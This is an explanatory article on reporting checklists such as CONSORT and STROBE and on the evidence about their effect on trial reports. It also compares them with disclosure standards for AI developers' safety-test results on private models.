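# Reporting checklists as disclosure standards, from clinical trials to safety results on private AI models

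## What is a reporting checklist, and what problem does it solve?

A reporting checklist is a list of the facts that researchers must state when they publish a study, so that other people can judge the study and use its result. Most readers see only the written report, so they usually have no other way to learn a fact it leaves out. The oldest checklist still in use dates from 1996 and covers randomised trials, the experiments doctors rely on to learn whether a treatment works. Medical researchers have since written checklists for most other kinds of study, and machine learning researchers have followed their example. Some of the newest checklists cover the tests that AI companies run to learn whether a model could help someone cause serious harm.

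### A result without its method

Suppose a journal prints this report of a trial: "Two hundred patients with chronic back pain took either a new drug or the standard one, a hundred on each. After twelve weeks, 60% of patients on the new drug had improved, against 45% on the standard drug." The investigators don't say how they decided who took which drug, or how many patients left before the twelve weeks were up. Readers need both facts to judge whether the new drug helps 15 more patients in every hundred, as the results suggest, or is no better than the standard one.

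The way patients are assigned to drugs can change a trial's results. Suppose mild cases improve 70% of the time and severe cases 20% of the time, whichever drug they take. If doctors who hoped the new drug would work gave it to 80 mild and 20 severe cases, 60 of those 100 patients would improve. If the group taking the other drug had 50 mild and 50 severe cases, 45 would improve. The published figures would make the new drug look better, even though the two drugs are equally good.

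Drop-outs can produce the same numbers. Suppose the two groups were alike at the start and 45 patients in each improved. If 25 patients who were doing badly on the new drug stopped taking it because of side effects, and the investigators counted only those who stayed, the new drug's result would be 45 out of 75, again 60%.

In a randomised trial, investigators guard against these errors by assigning participants to treatments by chance, so that the groups differ only by chance and by treatment. But a doctor who can see that the next patient will get the standard drug may hold a mild case back for a later place in the sequence. Investigators therefore hide the next assignment from the people who enrol participants, which is called allocation concealment. Many use a central computer or telephone service, and others use numbered, sealed envelopes. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell,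 Chan and colleagues, 2025) quotes one team that lined its envelopes with foil and filmed them to show that nobody had opened them early. It also reports that trials with inadequate or unclear concealment have produced larger estimates of treatment effects than trials that described adequate concealment.

After patients are assigned to treatments, blinding keeps patients, carers or the people who assess outcomes from knowing which treatment each patient received, so that their expectations cannot affect the result. It matters most for subjective outcomes such as pain.

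A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions of a trial, would capture the true effect 95% of the time. For the invented trial, the interval around the 15-point difference runs from about 1 to 29 points. This interval accounts only for chance. It would be about the same if steered assignment or selective drop-out had produced the difference, yet many readers would take the benefit as established because the interval excludes zero.

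Real trials are vulnerable to the same problem, though usually less severely. *Bias and Loss to Follow‐Up in Cardiovascular Randomized Trials* (2020) covers 117 trials from eight leading journals. The median trial lost track of only 2% of its participants, yet between 2% and 16% of the trials would no longer have had a statistically significant result under plausible assumptions about how the missing patients had fared. Readers can do this kind of calculation only if the investigators report how many patients were missing from each group.

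The choice of analysis also matters. *Analyzing the same data in two ways*, a demonstration in the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*, presents one hypothetical chemotherapy trial in two articles, the first using poor methods and the second good ones. The articles reach opposite conclusions from the same data. The errors and omissions in the poor version all came from real articles in leading cancer journals, although no single article contained them all.

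### Guidelines, endorsement and enforcement

A reporting guideline is a published minimum set of items that a report of a given kind of study should include, usually with a checklist and a paper that explains each item. The EQUATOR Network's *What is a reporting guideline?* adds that a guideline's developers must use an explicit method and explain how they arrived at the list. The minimum is meant to let a reader understand the study, another researcher repeat it, a doctor act on it and a reviewer combine it with similar studies. Hopewell and colleagues open their guidance with the principle behind this, in the words of the late Doug Altman, one of the leaders of the CONSORT guideline for randomised trials: "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done." The EQUATOR Network, an international group of academics, keeps a database of more than 600 guidelines, including CONSORT and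 STROBE, which covers observational studies.

Completeness of reporting is the share of required items that a report adequately states. If a guideline has ten items and a report adequately states four, its completeness is 40%. Researchers who study many reports at once often measure instead the proportion of trials that state a particular item, such as the method of allocation concealment. Both measures are crude because they give every item the same weight. A missing registration number counts as much as a missing account of drop-outs, though only the missing account of drop-outs can overturn the result.

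A guideline does not bind authors by itself, so its effect depends largely on how journals use it. Endorsement means that a journal or other body recommends or requires a guideline, whether or not anyone checks that authors follow it. In *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) counted three practices as endorsement: an editorial supporting the guideline, a line in the instructions to authors, or a requirement that authors submit a completed checklist. The medical journal BMJ follows the third and strictest practice. Its *Reporting guidelines* require authors to upload a file that gives the page of their article on which each checklist item appears.

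To enforce a guideline, someone must also compare the report with it and withhold acceptance until the authors fill the gaps. An author can enter a page number for an item that the page barely covers, and the entry will stand unless an editor checks the page. Turner and colleagues wanted to account for such checking in their review but found too little information about what editors did.

### Complete, sound and true

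A reporting checklist directly addresses whether the report of a study is complete. That question is easy to confuse with whether the investigators ran the study well and whether the conclusion is true, but answering it does not settle either of those.

A complete report can describe a bad study. If the investigators in the back-pain trial had written that they gave the new drug to patients born on even dates and left 25 drop-outs out of the analysis, they would have disclosed what a reader needs. But the trial would be badly biased, since any doctor who knows a patient's date of birth knows the assignment in advance. Adequate reporting and flawed design often occur together. *Characteristics and research waste of immunotherapy randomized clinical trials* (2026) examines 74 published trials, of which 62 met its standard for adequate reporting and 37 had at least one avoidable design flaw.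 Even if all 12 inadequately reported trials were among the flawed ones, at least 25 trials were both adequately reported and flawed.

Careful methods can also go unreported. *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials* (Soares, Daniels and colleagues, 2004) compared 58 published papers with the protocols and records of the cancer trials behind them, all run by the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, a publicly funded American group. Every trial had concealed its allocation through a central office, but only 24 of the papers mentioned this. The group had calculated the necessary sample size in advance for 44 trials but reported the calculation in only nine papers. A reader who took silence as a sign of bad method would have underrated many careful trials.

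Results from that group probably don't generalise very far, since its protocols had to pass several rounds of review, including one by the National Cancer Institute. Pildal, Chan and colleagues (2005), in *Comparison of descriptions of allocation concealment in trial protocols*, looked at a more mixed set of 102 trials. In 83 of them, the published article left allocation concealment unclear. The protocols showed adequate concealment in 33 of those 83 trials and inadequate concealment in one, and were also unclear in the other 49. An unclear published report is therefore weak evidence either way about whether the method was adequate. Harwood, Albury and colleagues (2026), in *What influences whether researchers adhere to healthcare reporting guidelines successfully?*, note that a gap may be an accidental omission, an oversight in the research or a cover-up, and that readers cannot tell which.

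A statement in a report can also be inaccurate. For *Randomized trials published in some Chinese journals* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2009), trained interviewers telephoned the researchers behind 2,235 articles that described themselves as randomised trials. Only 207 of the trials, about 9%, had used a proper method of randomisation. Most of the other researchers had misunderstood what randomisation requires, but 115 understood it and used the label anyway. Someone who checked the articles only for the word "randomised" would have passed nearly all of them.

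Even a well-run trial can reach a false conclusion by chance, which is why investigators report a confidence interval, and a badly run one can happen to be right. Readers need a complete report before they can judge whether a conclusion is true. They then weigh how well the investigators worked, how precise the result is and what other studies have found.

A reporting checklist is best understood as a disclosure standard. It sets out what authors must report but leaves the choice of methods to them. Hopewell and colleagues state that CONSORT is not a tool for assessing quality and does not prescribe correct methods for every trial. A checklist may still indirectly improve how trials are conducted, because investigators who know they must describe how they concealed treatment allocation have a reason to conceal it. Soares and colleagues expected CONSORT to help in this way, but a high score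 for complete reporting does not prove that it has.

### Safety tests on private models

The same problem arises when an AI company reports a safety test on one of its own models. Among these cases, this report focuses on private models, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), training data or internal versions outsiders cannot examine, even if they can use the model through a paid interface. The company usually publishes its results in a model report, also called a model card or system card, which describes the model and the tests run on it. Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

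A model report might contain this entry: "On 200 questions about solving problems in a virology laboratory, the model scored 38%. We conclude that it cannot give expert help to someone trying to make a biological weapon." Like the back-pain trial, the entry gives a result and a conclusion but very little about how the test was run. If the company left its safety filters on, the model may have refused 100 of the questions and answered 76 of the other 100 correctly. The score would still be 38%, but it would reflect the filters more than the model's knowledge, and a user who bypassed them would have access to a far more capable system.

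The score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, fine-tuning (extra training), attempts and computing budget that the testers used to draw out the model's best performance. A single attempt without tools may fall well short of what a determined user could obtain. The score also means little without a baseline, such as the score of human experts or an earlier model. A score of 38% is alarming if practising virologists average 35% on the same questions, but much less so if they average 90%.

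*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, partly because reports often leave out important details. It notes that readers may be unable to tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits, weak elicitation or the effect of safeguards. Like CONSORT, the standard governs what is reported rather than the quality of the test, so a company can comply while reporting a badly flawed test if it discloses enough for an outside reviewer to see the flaws.

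AI differs from medicine in ways that make disclosure more important and harder to secure. The company that reports on a model also sells it. Drug companies have the same conflict of interest, and McCaslin and colleagues recall that Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. But a drug company ordinarily has to satisfy someone else before it can sell. In the sample that Wu and colleagues studied, the trials of drugs awaiting approval were all properly randomised, and they credit the Chinese drug regulator, which had to approve every such trial. An AI developer commonly chooses the test, runs it or hires the people who do, interprets the score and writes the report, often under pressure to meet a release date.

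Model reports usually don't go through a journal editor either. Companies publish them themselves, alongside the product, so no one outside the company can send a report back before readers see it. A developer may announce that it follows a guideline, but unless an outsider checks, only the developer enforces it.

The last difference is that safety tests can be harder to repeat. Doctors who doubt a trial of an approved drug can obtain the drug and run another trial. Outsiders who doubt a safety test may have access to neither the version of the model that the company tested nor the questions, and McCaslin and colleagues concede that even a very detailed model report may not make every result repeatable. Developers also have a legitimate reason to withhold details that could help an attacker, which gives readers one more possible explanation for any gap they find. Soares and colleagues could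 discover that trials with incomplete papers had been done well because the protocols were on file and the group's statisticians were willing to check the data. Readers of a model report seldom have such a file, so they generally cannot recover what the company leaves out.

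## How do CONSORT and STROBE work?

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) lists what authors should state about a randomised trial. STROBE (Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology) does the same for studies in which researchers observe people without choosing their treatment. Each has a short checklist and a much longer paper that explains the reason for every item and gives examples of good reporting from published studies.

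### The evidence behind CONSORT

CONSORT grew out of two 1994 initiatives, known as SORT and Asilomar, and first appeared in 1996. In *Empirical evidence of bias* (1995), Schulz and colleagues showed why omissions from trial reports matter. They took 250 pregnancy and childbirth trials from 33 meta-analyses, which pool several trials of the same treatment, and checked whether trials with weaker or unreported safeguards gave larger treatment effects.

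They measured each effect as an odds ratio, which is the odds of an event in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group. The odds are the number of people who have the event divided by the number who don't. For an unwanted event such as an infection, a ratio of 1 means the treatment made no difference, and a lower ratio suggests a benefit. Compared with trials with reported adequate allocation concealment, trials with inadequate concealment exaggerated the odds ratio by 41%, and trials whose reports left the method unclear exaggerated it by 30%. Trials that were not double-blind exaggerated it by 17%.

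Suppose half of all patients get an infection whether or not they receive a treatment. An exaggeration of 41% would turn the true odds ratio of 1 into 0.59, so the treatment would appear to cut the infection rate from 50% to about 37%. An exaggeration of 30% would make the rate appear to fall to about 41%.

The result for unclear reports is the most relevant to a reporting guideline. Readers who assumed that trials used sound methods when the reports didn't describe them would, on average, have accepted inflated results. Soares and colleagues later found that many trials had sound methods that their reports didn't mention. The two findings are compatible because the average includes both sound trials and badly biased ones.

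Schulz and colleagues did not find larger effects in trials that reported excluding participants after randomisation than in other trials, but they warned that incomplete reporting might explain this. If investigators dropped patients without mentioning it, their trial would have looked like one without exclusions.

Later research suggests that the typical bias is smaller and that the 1995 figures are too high as a general guide. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 24 studies that compared trials with and without particular safeguards. Inadequate or unclear concealment was associated with odds ratios exaggerated by about 10% on average (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%). In the infection example, a bias of that size would make a useless treatment appear to lower the rate from 50% to about 47%. The bias seemed larger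 for subjective outcomes, and the effect of drop-outs remained unclear. Other faults in trials with poor concealment may explain some of the association, but the case for reporting concealment still holds.

### How a revision is made

CONSORT was revised in 2001, when the explanatory paper was added, and again in 2010 and 2025. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team behind the latest revision drew up a list of possible changes. They searched the literature for comments on the 2010 version, collected evidence on what biases trials, and took recommendations from researchers who had written supplementary checklists for CONSORT.

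The team put the list to a Delphi survey, in which participants rate proposals over several rounds. They used a five-point scale to rate how strongly they agreed with including each item. The first round had 317 respondents and the third had 290. Participants included 198 statisticians, methodologists or epidemiologists, 47 journal editors and 17 patient representatives. In March 2023, 30 invited experts discussed the results at a two-day online meeting. They held advisory polls where opinions differed, and the team set no threshold for agreement. A smaller executive group then settled the wording and sent the draft back to the experts for comment.

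The checklist is therefore a judgement about what readers need, made mostly by specialists in research methods. The items have different grounds. The item on concealment is based on measurements of bias, whereas authors should put the word "randomised" in the title because people who index medical databases may otherwise fail to classify the report as a trial.

### What the 2025 checklist asks for

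The 2025 checklist has 30 items, some split into lettered parts, for 42 entries in all. Fourteen items cover the methods, seven cover the results, and the rest cover the title and abstract, open science, the introduction and the discussion. Authors can put the information wherever it fits in their article, as long as it is clear and detailed enough.

For the assignment sequence, authors must report who generated it and how. The word "random" is not enough, because some investigators have used it for predictable methods such as alternating between treatments. Authors must also describe any restriction on the sequence. Many investigators assign patients in blocks to keep the groups equal in size. In every block of four, for example, two patients get each treatment. If the treatments are not blinded, a doctor who knows the block size and has seen the first three assignments can work out the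 fourth. Readers cannot see this weakness if the report omits the block size.

For allocation concealment, authors must describe the mechanism that hid the next assignment and state whether the people who enrolled patients had access to the sequence. Sealed envelopes offer little protection if the doctor who recruits patients also drew up the sequence and can consult it. Hopewell and colleagues cite a survey of trial reports in 199 medical journals, in which 63% of the reports did not make clear whether the person who generated the sequence also allocated the patients.

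To meet CONSORT's item on blinding, authors must report who did not know which treatment participants received and how the investigators kept it from them. Many authors write only that a trial was "double blind", a term with no settled meaning. In a survey about 200 trials described this way, authors reported 18 different combinations of people who had been kept unaware. A painkiller trial could be called double blind even if the staff who recorded patients' pain knew who was taking the drug, and their expectations could have shifted the scores.

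Under CONSORT's outcomes item, a trial report should state what was measured, how it was expressed for each patient, how patients' results were combined and the time point. Suppose investigators test a treatment for depression and measure symptoms after two, four, six and eight weeks. They could express the result as the average change in score or as the share of patients whose score fell by at least half, which gives eight possible results. If they reported only that "depression improved", readers could not tell whether they had picked the most flattering one. A separate item covers important changes made after the trial began, with reasons. Authors often leave such changes out. Hopewell and colleagues describe two comparisons of protocols with publications, in which primary outcomes differed in 62% of 102 trials and 40% of 48. None of the 150 reports mentioned a change.

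A new item covers the treatment patients actually received, which may differ from what the protocol prescribed. If half the patients in a drug trial stopped taking their tablets in the first week, a finding of no benefit would be weak evidence that the drug doesn't work. In a review of 192 drug trials in leading journals, only a third of the reports gave figures for how well patients kept to their medication.

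Authors must also state which patients each analysis includes, which group each patient is counted in, and how they handled missing data. Intention-to-treat analysis, which is widely recommended, keeps every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they never took the treatment. This preserves the comparison that randomisation created. Some authors report a "modified" intention-to-treat analysis, which can mean almost any set of exclusions, so under the guidance, authors should avoid the term and say exactly whom they included.

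The method for filling in missing data can also introduce error. Some investigators replace a missing final score with the patient's last recorded one. If the disease steadily worsens, patients who leave early are then counted with a healthier score than they would have had at the end. A drug with unpleasant side effects could therefore appear to slow the disease just because those effects made patients leave the trial sooner. Readers can suspect this only if the authors name the method and report how many patients had missing data.

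Two items on harms require authors to report how they looked for harms and all the harms they found in each group. Investigators who ask every patient about nausea at each visit will usually record more of it than investigators who wait for patients to complain. If a report omits the method, readers could mistake a less thorough search for a safer drug. In a review of 184 drug trials in four prominent journals, 28% of the reports gave no details of how investigators had collected data on harms. Hopewell and colleagues also discourage authors from reporting only harms above a certain frequency, since a rare harm can be serious.

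Under the item on data sharing, authors should state where and how others can obtain anonymised data on individual patients and the analysis code. With the data, others can find mistakes in the analysis and, in the worst cases, fraud that no reader could detect from the article. They can also find results that were left out. A reanalysis of patient data from six trials of the drug gabapentin found important harms that the published reports had not disclosed. However, authors can meet the item without sharing their data if they explain why they cannot share it. Some covid-19 trial teams said they would share data and then did not.

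### What changed in 2025

By the team's count, the revision added seven items, revised three and deleted one. Besides those on data sharing, harms, treatment delivery and the handling of missing patients, the new items cover the authors' conflicts of interest, patient or public involvement in the research, and the criteria for choosing hospitals and practitioners. These criteria matter especially in surgery, because an operation that works well for surgeons who perform it every week may work less well for those who rarely do. Readers can't see that limit if the report doesn't describe the surgeons.

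The new item on conflicts of interest joins an older one on funding, which covers the funders' role in designing, running, analysing and reporting the trial. In the research that Hopewell and colleagues review, trials funded by industry exaggerated effects by 5% on average (confidence interval −6% to 15%), which could be due to chance. Trials at high risk of influence by an industry funder exaggerated them by 12% (3% to 19%). The two intervals overlap, so it remains unclear whether the funder's role matters more than the source of the money.

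The deleted item, on how far the findings apply to other patients and settings, became part of the item on limitations. The team also created the open science section, which brings together trial registration, access to the protocol and statistical analysis plan, data sharing, and funding. It revised CONSORT alongside SPIRIT, a 2013 checklist for trial protocols, and aligned the wording of the two. A reader with a trial's protocol and report can now more easily compare what the investigators planned with what they did.

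### The flow diagram

CONSORT also calls for a diagram that follows the patients in each group through enrolment, assignment, follow-up and analysis. It shows how many patients remained at each stage, how many left, and why. Readers can use these counts to check whether the patients in the final analysis are still the ones who were randomly assigned to each group.

A hypothetical trial assigns 100 patients to a new treatment and 100 to a control treatment. More patients stop taking the new treatment because it is harder to tolerate, and the investigators record recovery only among those who finish.

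| | New treatment | Control treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned at random | 100 | 100 |
| Dropped out | 30 | 10 |
| Finished treatment | 70 | 90 |
| Recovered among those who finished | 42 | 45 |
| Recovery rate among those who finished | 60% | 50% |
| Recovery rate if drop-outs count as not recovered | 42% | 45% |

The new treatment is ahead by 10 percentage points if the researchers count only the patients who finished, but behind by three if they count everyone who dropped out as not recovered. A reader who sees only "60% against 50%" can't tell that the same trial could also support the opposite conclusion.

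The second calculation may be wrong, since some of the patients who left may have recovered. If drop-outs recovered at the same rate in both groups, the two treatments would tie if that rate were 15%, and the new treatment would do better if it were higher. But the rates may well differ. If all 30 drop-outs from the new treatment recovered and none of the 10 from the control did, the new treatment would lead by 27 points. In the opposite case, it would trail by 13. The diagram doesn't show which of these is closest to the truth, but it shows how much the result depends on the missing patients. The reasons for leaving help readers judge which assumption is plausible. Patients who moved house probably fared much like the rest, but those who left because they were getting worse probably did not recover.

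Such gaps are common. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of trials in four leading general medical journals, where the median trial lacked the outcome for about 9% of its participants, and a review of palliative care trials, where the figure was 23%. CONSORT sets no fixed format for the diagram, and investigators often cannot say how many people they considered before enrolment. That number matters less because it does not affect the comparison between the groups, though it helps readers judge whether the participants resemble other patients.

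### STROBE and studies without random assignment

Much medical knowledge comes from observational studies, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to smoke or to work with a dangerous chemical, and trials are usually too small or too short to detect rare or late side effects. Vandenbroucke, von Elm and colleagues (2007) report that about nine in ten research papers in clinical speciality journals describe observational studies. Their paper, *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, explains the STROBE checklist, which covers three common observational designs.

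Suppose researchers want to know whether a painkiller causes stomach ulcers. In a cohort study, they would follow people who take it and people who don't, and count the ulcers that develop in each group. In a case-control study, they would start with people who already have an ulcer, choose a comparison group without one, and ask how many in each group had taken the painkiller. In a cross-sectional study, they would examine a sample of people at one point in time and record both painkiller use and ulcers. This is quick, but it often leaves unclear whether the painkiller use or the ulcer came first.

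Researchers don't assign the treatment in any of these designs, so there is no assignment to conceal. People take the painkiller because they are in pain, and people in pain differ from others in ways that may affect their risk of an ulcer. A confounder is a factor that is linked to the exposure and independently affects the outcome. For example, 700 of 1,000 painkiller users might be over 60, compared with 200 of 1,000 non-users. If ulcers develop in 5% of people over 60 and 1% of younger people, whether or not they take the drug, 38 users and 18 non-users will have ulcers. The drug would seem to double the risk even though it has no effect on ulcers. To judge the result, readers need to know which confounders the researchers measured, why they chose those, and how they adjusted for them.

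The selection of participants can mislead just as badly. In a case-control study, the comparison group should represent the population the cases came from. Suppose 60% of ulcer patients had taken the painkiller, compared with 30% of the general population, which gives an odds ratio of 3.5. If the researchers instead drew their comparison group from an arthritis clinic where 60% of patients take the drug, the odds ratio would be 1 and the results would show no sign of the danger. Readers couldn't detect this mistake if the report described the comparison group only as "patients without ulcers".

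*The Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE) Statement* (von Elm, Altman and colleagues, 2007) reports that researchers often gave no reason for their choice of confounders, and that few reports of case-control studies in psychiatry explained how the researchers had identified cases and controls. In a survey of 49 long-term studies of stroke, 17 did not state who was eligible to take part.

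STROBE has 22 items, from the title and abstract through to funding. Eighteen are the same for all three designs and four vary, including the item on participants. For a cohort study, researchers must describe how they followed people up, while for a case-control study they must explain how they found their cases and chose their controls. Researchers should report the estimate both before and after adjusting for confounders, so that readers can see how much the adjustment changed it. In the painkiller example, the doubled risk would disappear once the researchers compared people of the same age.

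The STROBE checklist came from a process similar to CONSORT's but smaller. Twenty-three people, including epidemiologists, statisticians and journal editors, met in Bristol in September 2004 and drafted a list for each study design. A coordinating group then merged the lists and revised them in response to comments. Von Elm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically review the evidence for every item and that most contributors came from Europe and North America.

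Like CONSORT, STROBE warns against using its checklist to score the quality of a study. Von Elm and colleagues took several of their examples of good reporting from studies whose findings later research failed to confirm. They also did not want editors to impose a uniform style, and wrote that manuscripts should not be "STROBEd".

### The EQUATOR Network and the spread of guidelines

As guidelines multiplied, authors needed a way to find the right one. The EQUATOR (Enhancing the Quality and Transparency of Health Research) Network has a database of guidelines for this purpose. It also publishes advice on how to develop a guideline, which the CONSORT team followed for the 2025 revision.

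Many of the newer documents are extensions, which adapt an existing checklist to a particular design, subject or type of result. Hopewell and colleagues name 19 extensions of CONSORT as examples, and others cover trials of AI systems in medicine. An extension is useful when a design creates a risk that the main checklist does not address. In a cluster trial, for instance, investigators assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment. Patients in the same hospital tend to have similar results, so 1,000 patients in ten hospitals provide less information than 1,000 patients assigned individually. Leaving out the number of hospitals makes the trial look more precise than it is.

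STROBE also has extensions. *An Extension of the STROBE Statement for Observational Studies in Nutritional Epidemiology* describes STROBE-nut, which adds 24 recommendations for research on diet and disease. Twenty-one experts developed them using a three-round Delphi survey.

The drawback is more work for authors. A team reporting a cluster trial of a psychological therapy, with a patient questionnaire as its main outcome, could need the main CONSORT checklist and three or more extensions. The 2025 revision reduces this work a little by moving parts of the extensions on harms, outcomes and non-drug treatments into the main checklist. But the other extensions still follow earlier versions of CONSORT, and Hopewell and colleagues advise authors to keep using them until their developers can update them. For now, a team reporting a cluster trial must combine the 2025 checklist with an extension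 from 2012.

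## Did journals that adopted the guidelines publish more complete reports?

On average, trial reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete. They included several important details more often than reports in other journals did. It is much less certain that CONSORT caused the difference, because journals chose whether to endorse it and reporting was already improving. Even in endorsing journals, reports remained far from complete, and more than half did not adequately describe allocation concealment.

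### Endorsing and non-endorsing journals

Most of the evidence comes from *Consolidated standards of reporting trials (CONSORT) and the completeness of reporting*, the full version of the 2012 review by Turner and colleagues. They combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. In each evaluation, researchers read a set of published trial reports and recorded which details were adequately reported. The evaluations dealt with the 1996 and 2001 versions of CONSORT, and half covered 123 trials or fewer.

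Turner and colleagues could use 29 of the evaluations to compare endorsing with non-endorsing journals on 27 outcomes: the 22 checklist items, four details about blinding and a total score. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of them. Five of the differences were statistically significant at the 1% level, meaning a difference that large would arise less than 1% of the time if the two groups of journals reported trials equally well. Chance alone would usually produce no such differences in 27 comparisons.

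The results for single items are relative risks. Each is the share of trials in endorsing journals that adequately report the item, divided by the share in other journals. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value of 2 means the share is twice as large in endorsing journals.

| What authors should report | Relative risk | 99% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| How they concealed allocation | 1.81 | 1.25 to 2.61 |
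| How they chose the sample size | 1.61 | 1.13 to 2.29 |
| How they generated the random sequence | 1.59 | 1.38 to 1.84 |
| The scientific background | 1.07 | 1.01 to 1.14 |
| Details of the treatments | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Who could take part | 0.95 | 0.56 to 1.62 |

The first four differences in the table were significant, and the fifth significant difference was in the total score.

Authors adequately described allocation concealment in 45% of trials in endorsing journals (393 of 876) and 22% of trials elsewhere (329 of 1,520), a ratio of about 2.1. The pooled relative risk of 1.81 is lower because Turner and colleagues calculated a separate ratio for each of 16 evaluations and then took a weighted average. If 20% of trials in other journals adequately described concealment, a relative risk of 1.81 would mean about 36% in endorsing journals, with a confidence interval of 25% to 52%.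 The results of the 16 evaluations also varied more than chance would explain, so the difference at a particular journal could be much larger or smaller.

A relative risk also depends on how much reporting can improve. If 90% of authors already report an item, the relative risk cannot exceed 1.11, even if every author in an endorsing journal reports it. A value near 1 can therefore mean that a guideline had no effect or that most authors already reported the item.

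### Other explanations for the difference

None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment, and only four of the 53 publications describing them reported any adjustment for other differences between the groups, so the results could be confounded. Suppose endorsing CONSORT has no effect, but authors describe allocation concealment in 50% of trials in well-staffed journals and 20% of trials in journals with few editors. If well-staffed journals publish 80% of the trials in the endorsing group but only 10% of those in the other group, the shares that describe concealment will be 44% and 23%, which are almost the same as the real figures.

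Endorsing journals seem to differ from others. In a study of 1,039 Chinese medical journals, *A cross-sectional study of the endorsement proportion of reporting guidelines*, journals in the Science Citation Index, a selective international database, had about three times the odds of endorsing CONSORT that other journals had. *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials* (Vinkers, Lamberink and colleagues, 2021) found that authors in the most cited journals mentioned CONSORT more often and that trials in those journals had a lower estimated risk of bias. Such journals can attract better-run trials and reject badly written reports, whatever guideline they endorse.

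Comparing the same journals before and after they endorsed CONSORT accounts for lasting differences between journals. Turner and colleagues found 11 evaluations that did this. The share of trials that fully reported how many patients each analysis included rose from 38% to 76%. But reporting may have improved over the same years for other reasons, such as better training or pressure to register trials in advance. To isolate the effect of endorsement, researchers would need to know how reporting changed in journals that never endorsed CONSORT. Turner and colleagues found too little data on this to pool.

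Three of the reviewers, Altman, Moher and Schulz, also had a conflict of interest because they had led the development of CONSORT, as Turner and colleagues disclose. But some of the reviewers' choices made a favourable result less likely. They used 99% confidence intervals, which are wider than the usual 95% ones. When they could not establish whether a journal had endorsed CONSORT before it published a trial, they sometimes counted the trial as coming from an endorsing journal, which would tend to shrink the difference.

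The review could understate what CONSORT achieved. Some authors follow the checklist when their journal doesn't ask them to, which makes non-endorsing journals look better. Endorsement is also often weak. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* (Wang, Wolfram and Gilbert, 2024) examined the instructions to authors of 559 journals and found no standard way of endorsing a guideline or showing that a report follows it. Some journals may not tell authors which guidelines they endorse. A comparison based on endorsement is therefore poor evidence of what a journal could achieve by checking every report.

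Weak endorsement can change what authors claim more than what they disclose. *Reporting preclinical anesthesia study (REPEAT)* compares 41 articles from two journals that endorsed a guideline for preclinical research (research done before tests in people) with 241 articles from two journals that did not. Authors named a reporting guideline in 59% of the articles in endorsing journals and 0.8% of the others, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they reported most of the guideline's items. With only 41 articles in one group, the comparison could have missed moderate differences, but it is still a good reason not to treat naming a guideline as evidence of following it.

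### STROBE and other guidelines

*Impact of STROBE Statement Publication on Quality of Observational Study Reporting* (Bastuji-Garin, Sbidian and colleagues, 2013) shows how a general trend can look like the effect of a guideline. The researchers graded 456 observational studies published in four leading dermatology journals between 2004 and 2010. STROBE came out in 2007. The median study adequately reported 48% of the applicable STROBE items in 2004–05 and 58% in 2008–10. If the researchers had compared only those two periods, they might have credited STROBE with the improvement.

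But the median had already reached 58% in 2006–07, so the researchers also used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before an event and checks whether it changes afterwards. Before STROBE, the average score rose by 1.19 percentage points every six months. After STROBE, the estimated rise was 0.40 points smaller (95% confidence interval from 2.20 points smaller to 1.41 points larger). The researchers concluded that STROBE had not affected reporting, which is a little too strong, since the interval includes a worthwhile acceleration. They tested the effect of publishing STROBE, and a journal that required authors to use it might have had more success.

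*Quality of Reporting and Study Design of CKD Cohort Studies Assessing Mortality* reviewed studies that followed older people with chronic kidney disease and found a similar pattern. The median reporting score rose from 77.8 before STROBE to 83 afterwards. The result was essentially the same in journals that endorsed STROBE and in journals that did not. This suggests that something other than endorsement drove the increase, although the groups were small.

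For most other guidelines, there is hardly any evidence. In *Relation of completeness of reporting of health research to journals' endorsement*, Stevens, Shamseer and colleagues (2014) searched for evaluations of 101 guidelines, excluding CONSORT because Turner and colleagues had already covered it. They found evaluations relevant to endorsement for only nine, and could analyse the data for seven, including STROBE. Almost none of the differences between endorsing and non-endorsing journals were statistically significant.

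Stevens and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to tell whether the guidelines worked. Usually only one evaluation had examined a given item. The median comparison between endorsing and non-endorsing journals involved 85 studies, and the median comparison before and after endorsement involved 20. Stevens and colleagues noted that a company needs randomised trials before it can sell a new drug, while hundreds or even thousands of journals were encouraging authors to use guidelines without comparable evidence.

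### How reporting has changed over time

Until recently, researchers had to grade trial reports by hand, so most evaluations were small. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to grade 21,041 open-access articles from 1966 to 2024 against the 2010 version of CONSORT. The model received a full article and one checklist item at a time, and it returned a judgment of whether the article met the item, with a reason and a confidence level.

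The researchers first tested the model on 50 expert-annotated articles. When the model marked an item as reported, it was right 97% of the time, but it missed 23% of the reported items, which made articles look less complete than they were. To reduce this error, the researchers kept only the 91% of judgements that the model labelled high-confidence, which were considerably more accurate. Human reviewers also checked 70 articles from the main collection and rated 81% of the model's assessments correct, 10% partly correct and 8% incorrect. When an event, such as a change to the trial's methods, had not occurred, the model often marked the item as unreported, so the researchers dropped four items of this kind.

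Average completeness rose from 27% in articles published before 1990 to 34% in the 1990s and 57% from 2010 onwards. CONSORT was published and revised over the same period, but the study had no comparison group to separate the guideline's effect from that of other changes. The low scores before 1990 are unsurprising, since authors had no CONSORT checklist to follow.

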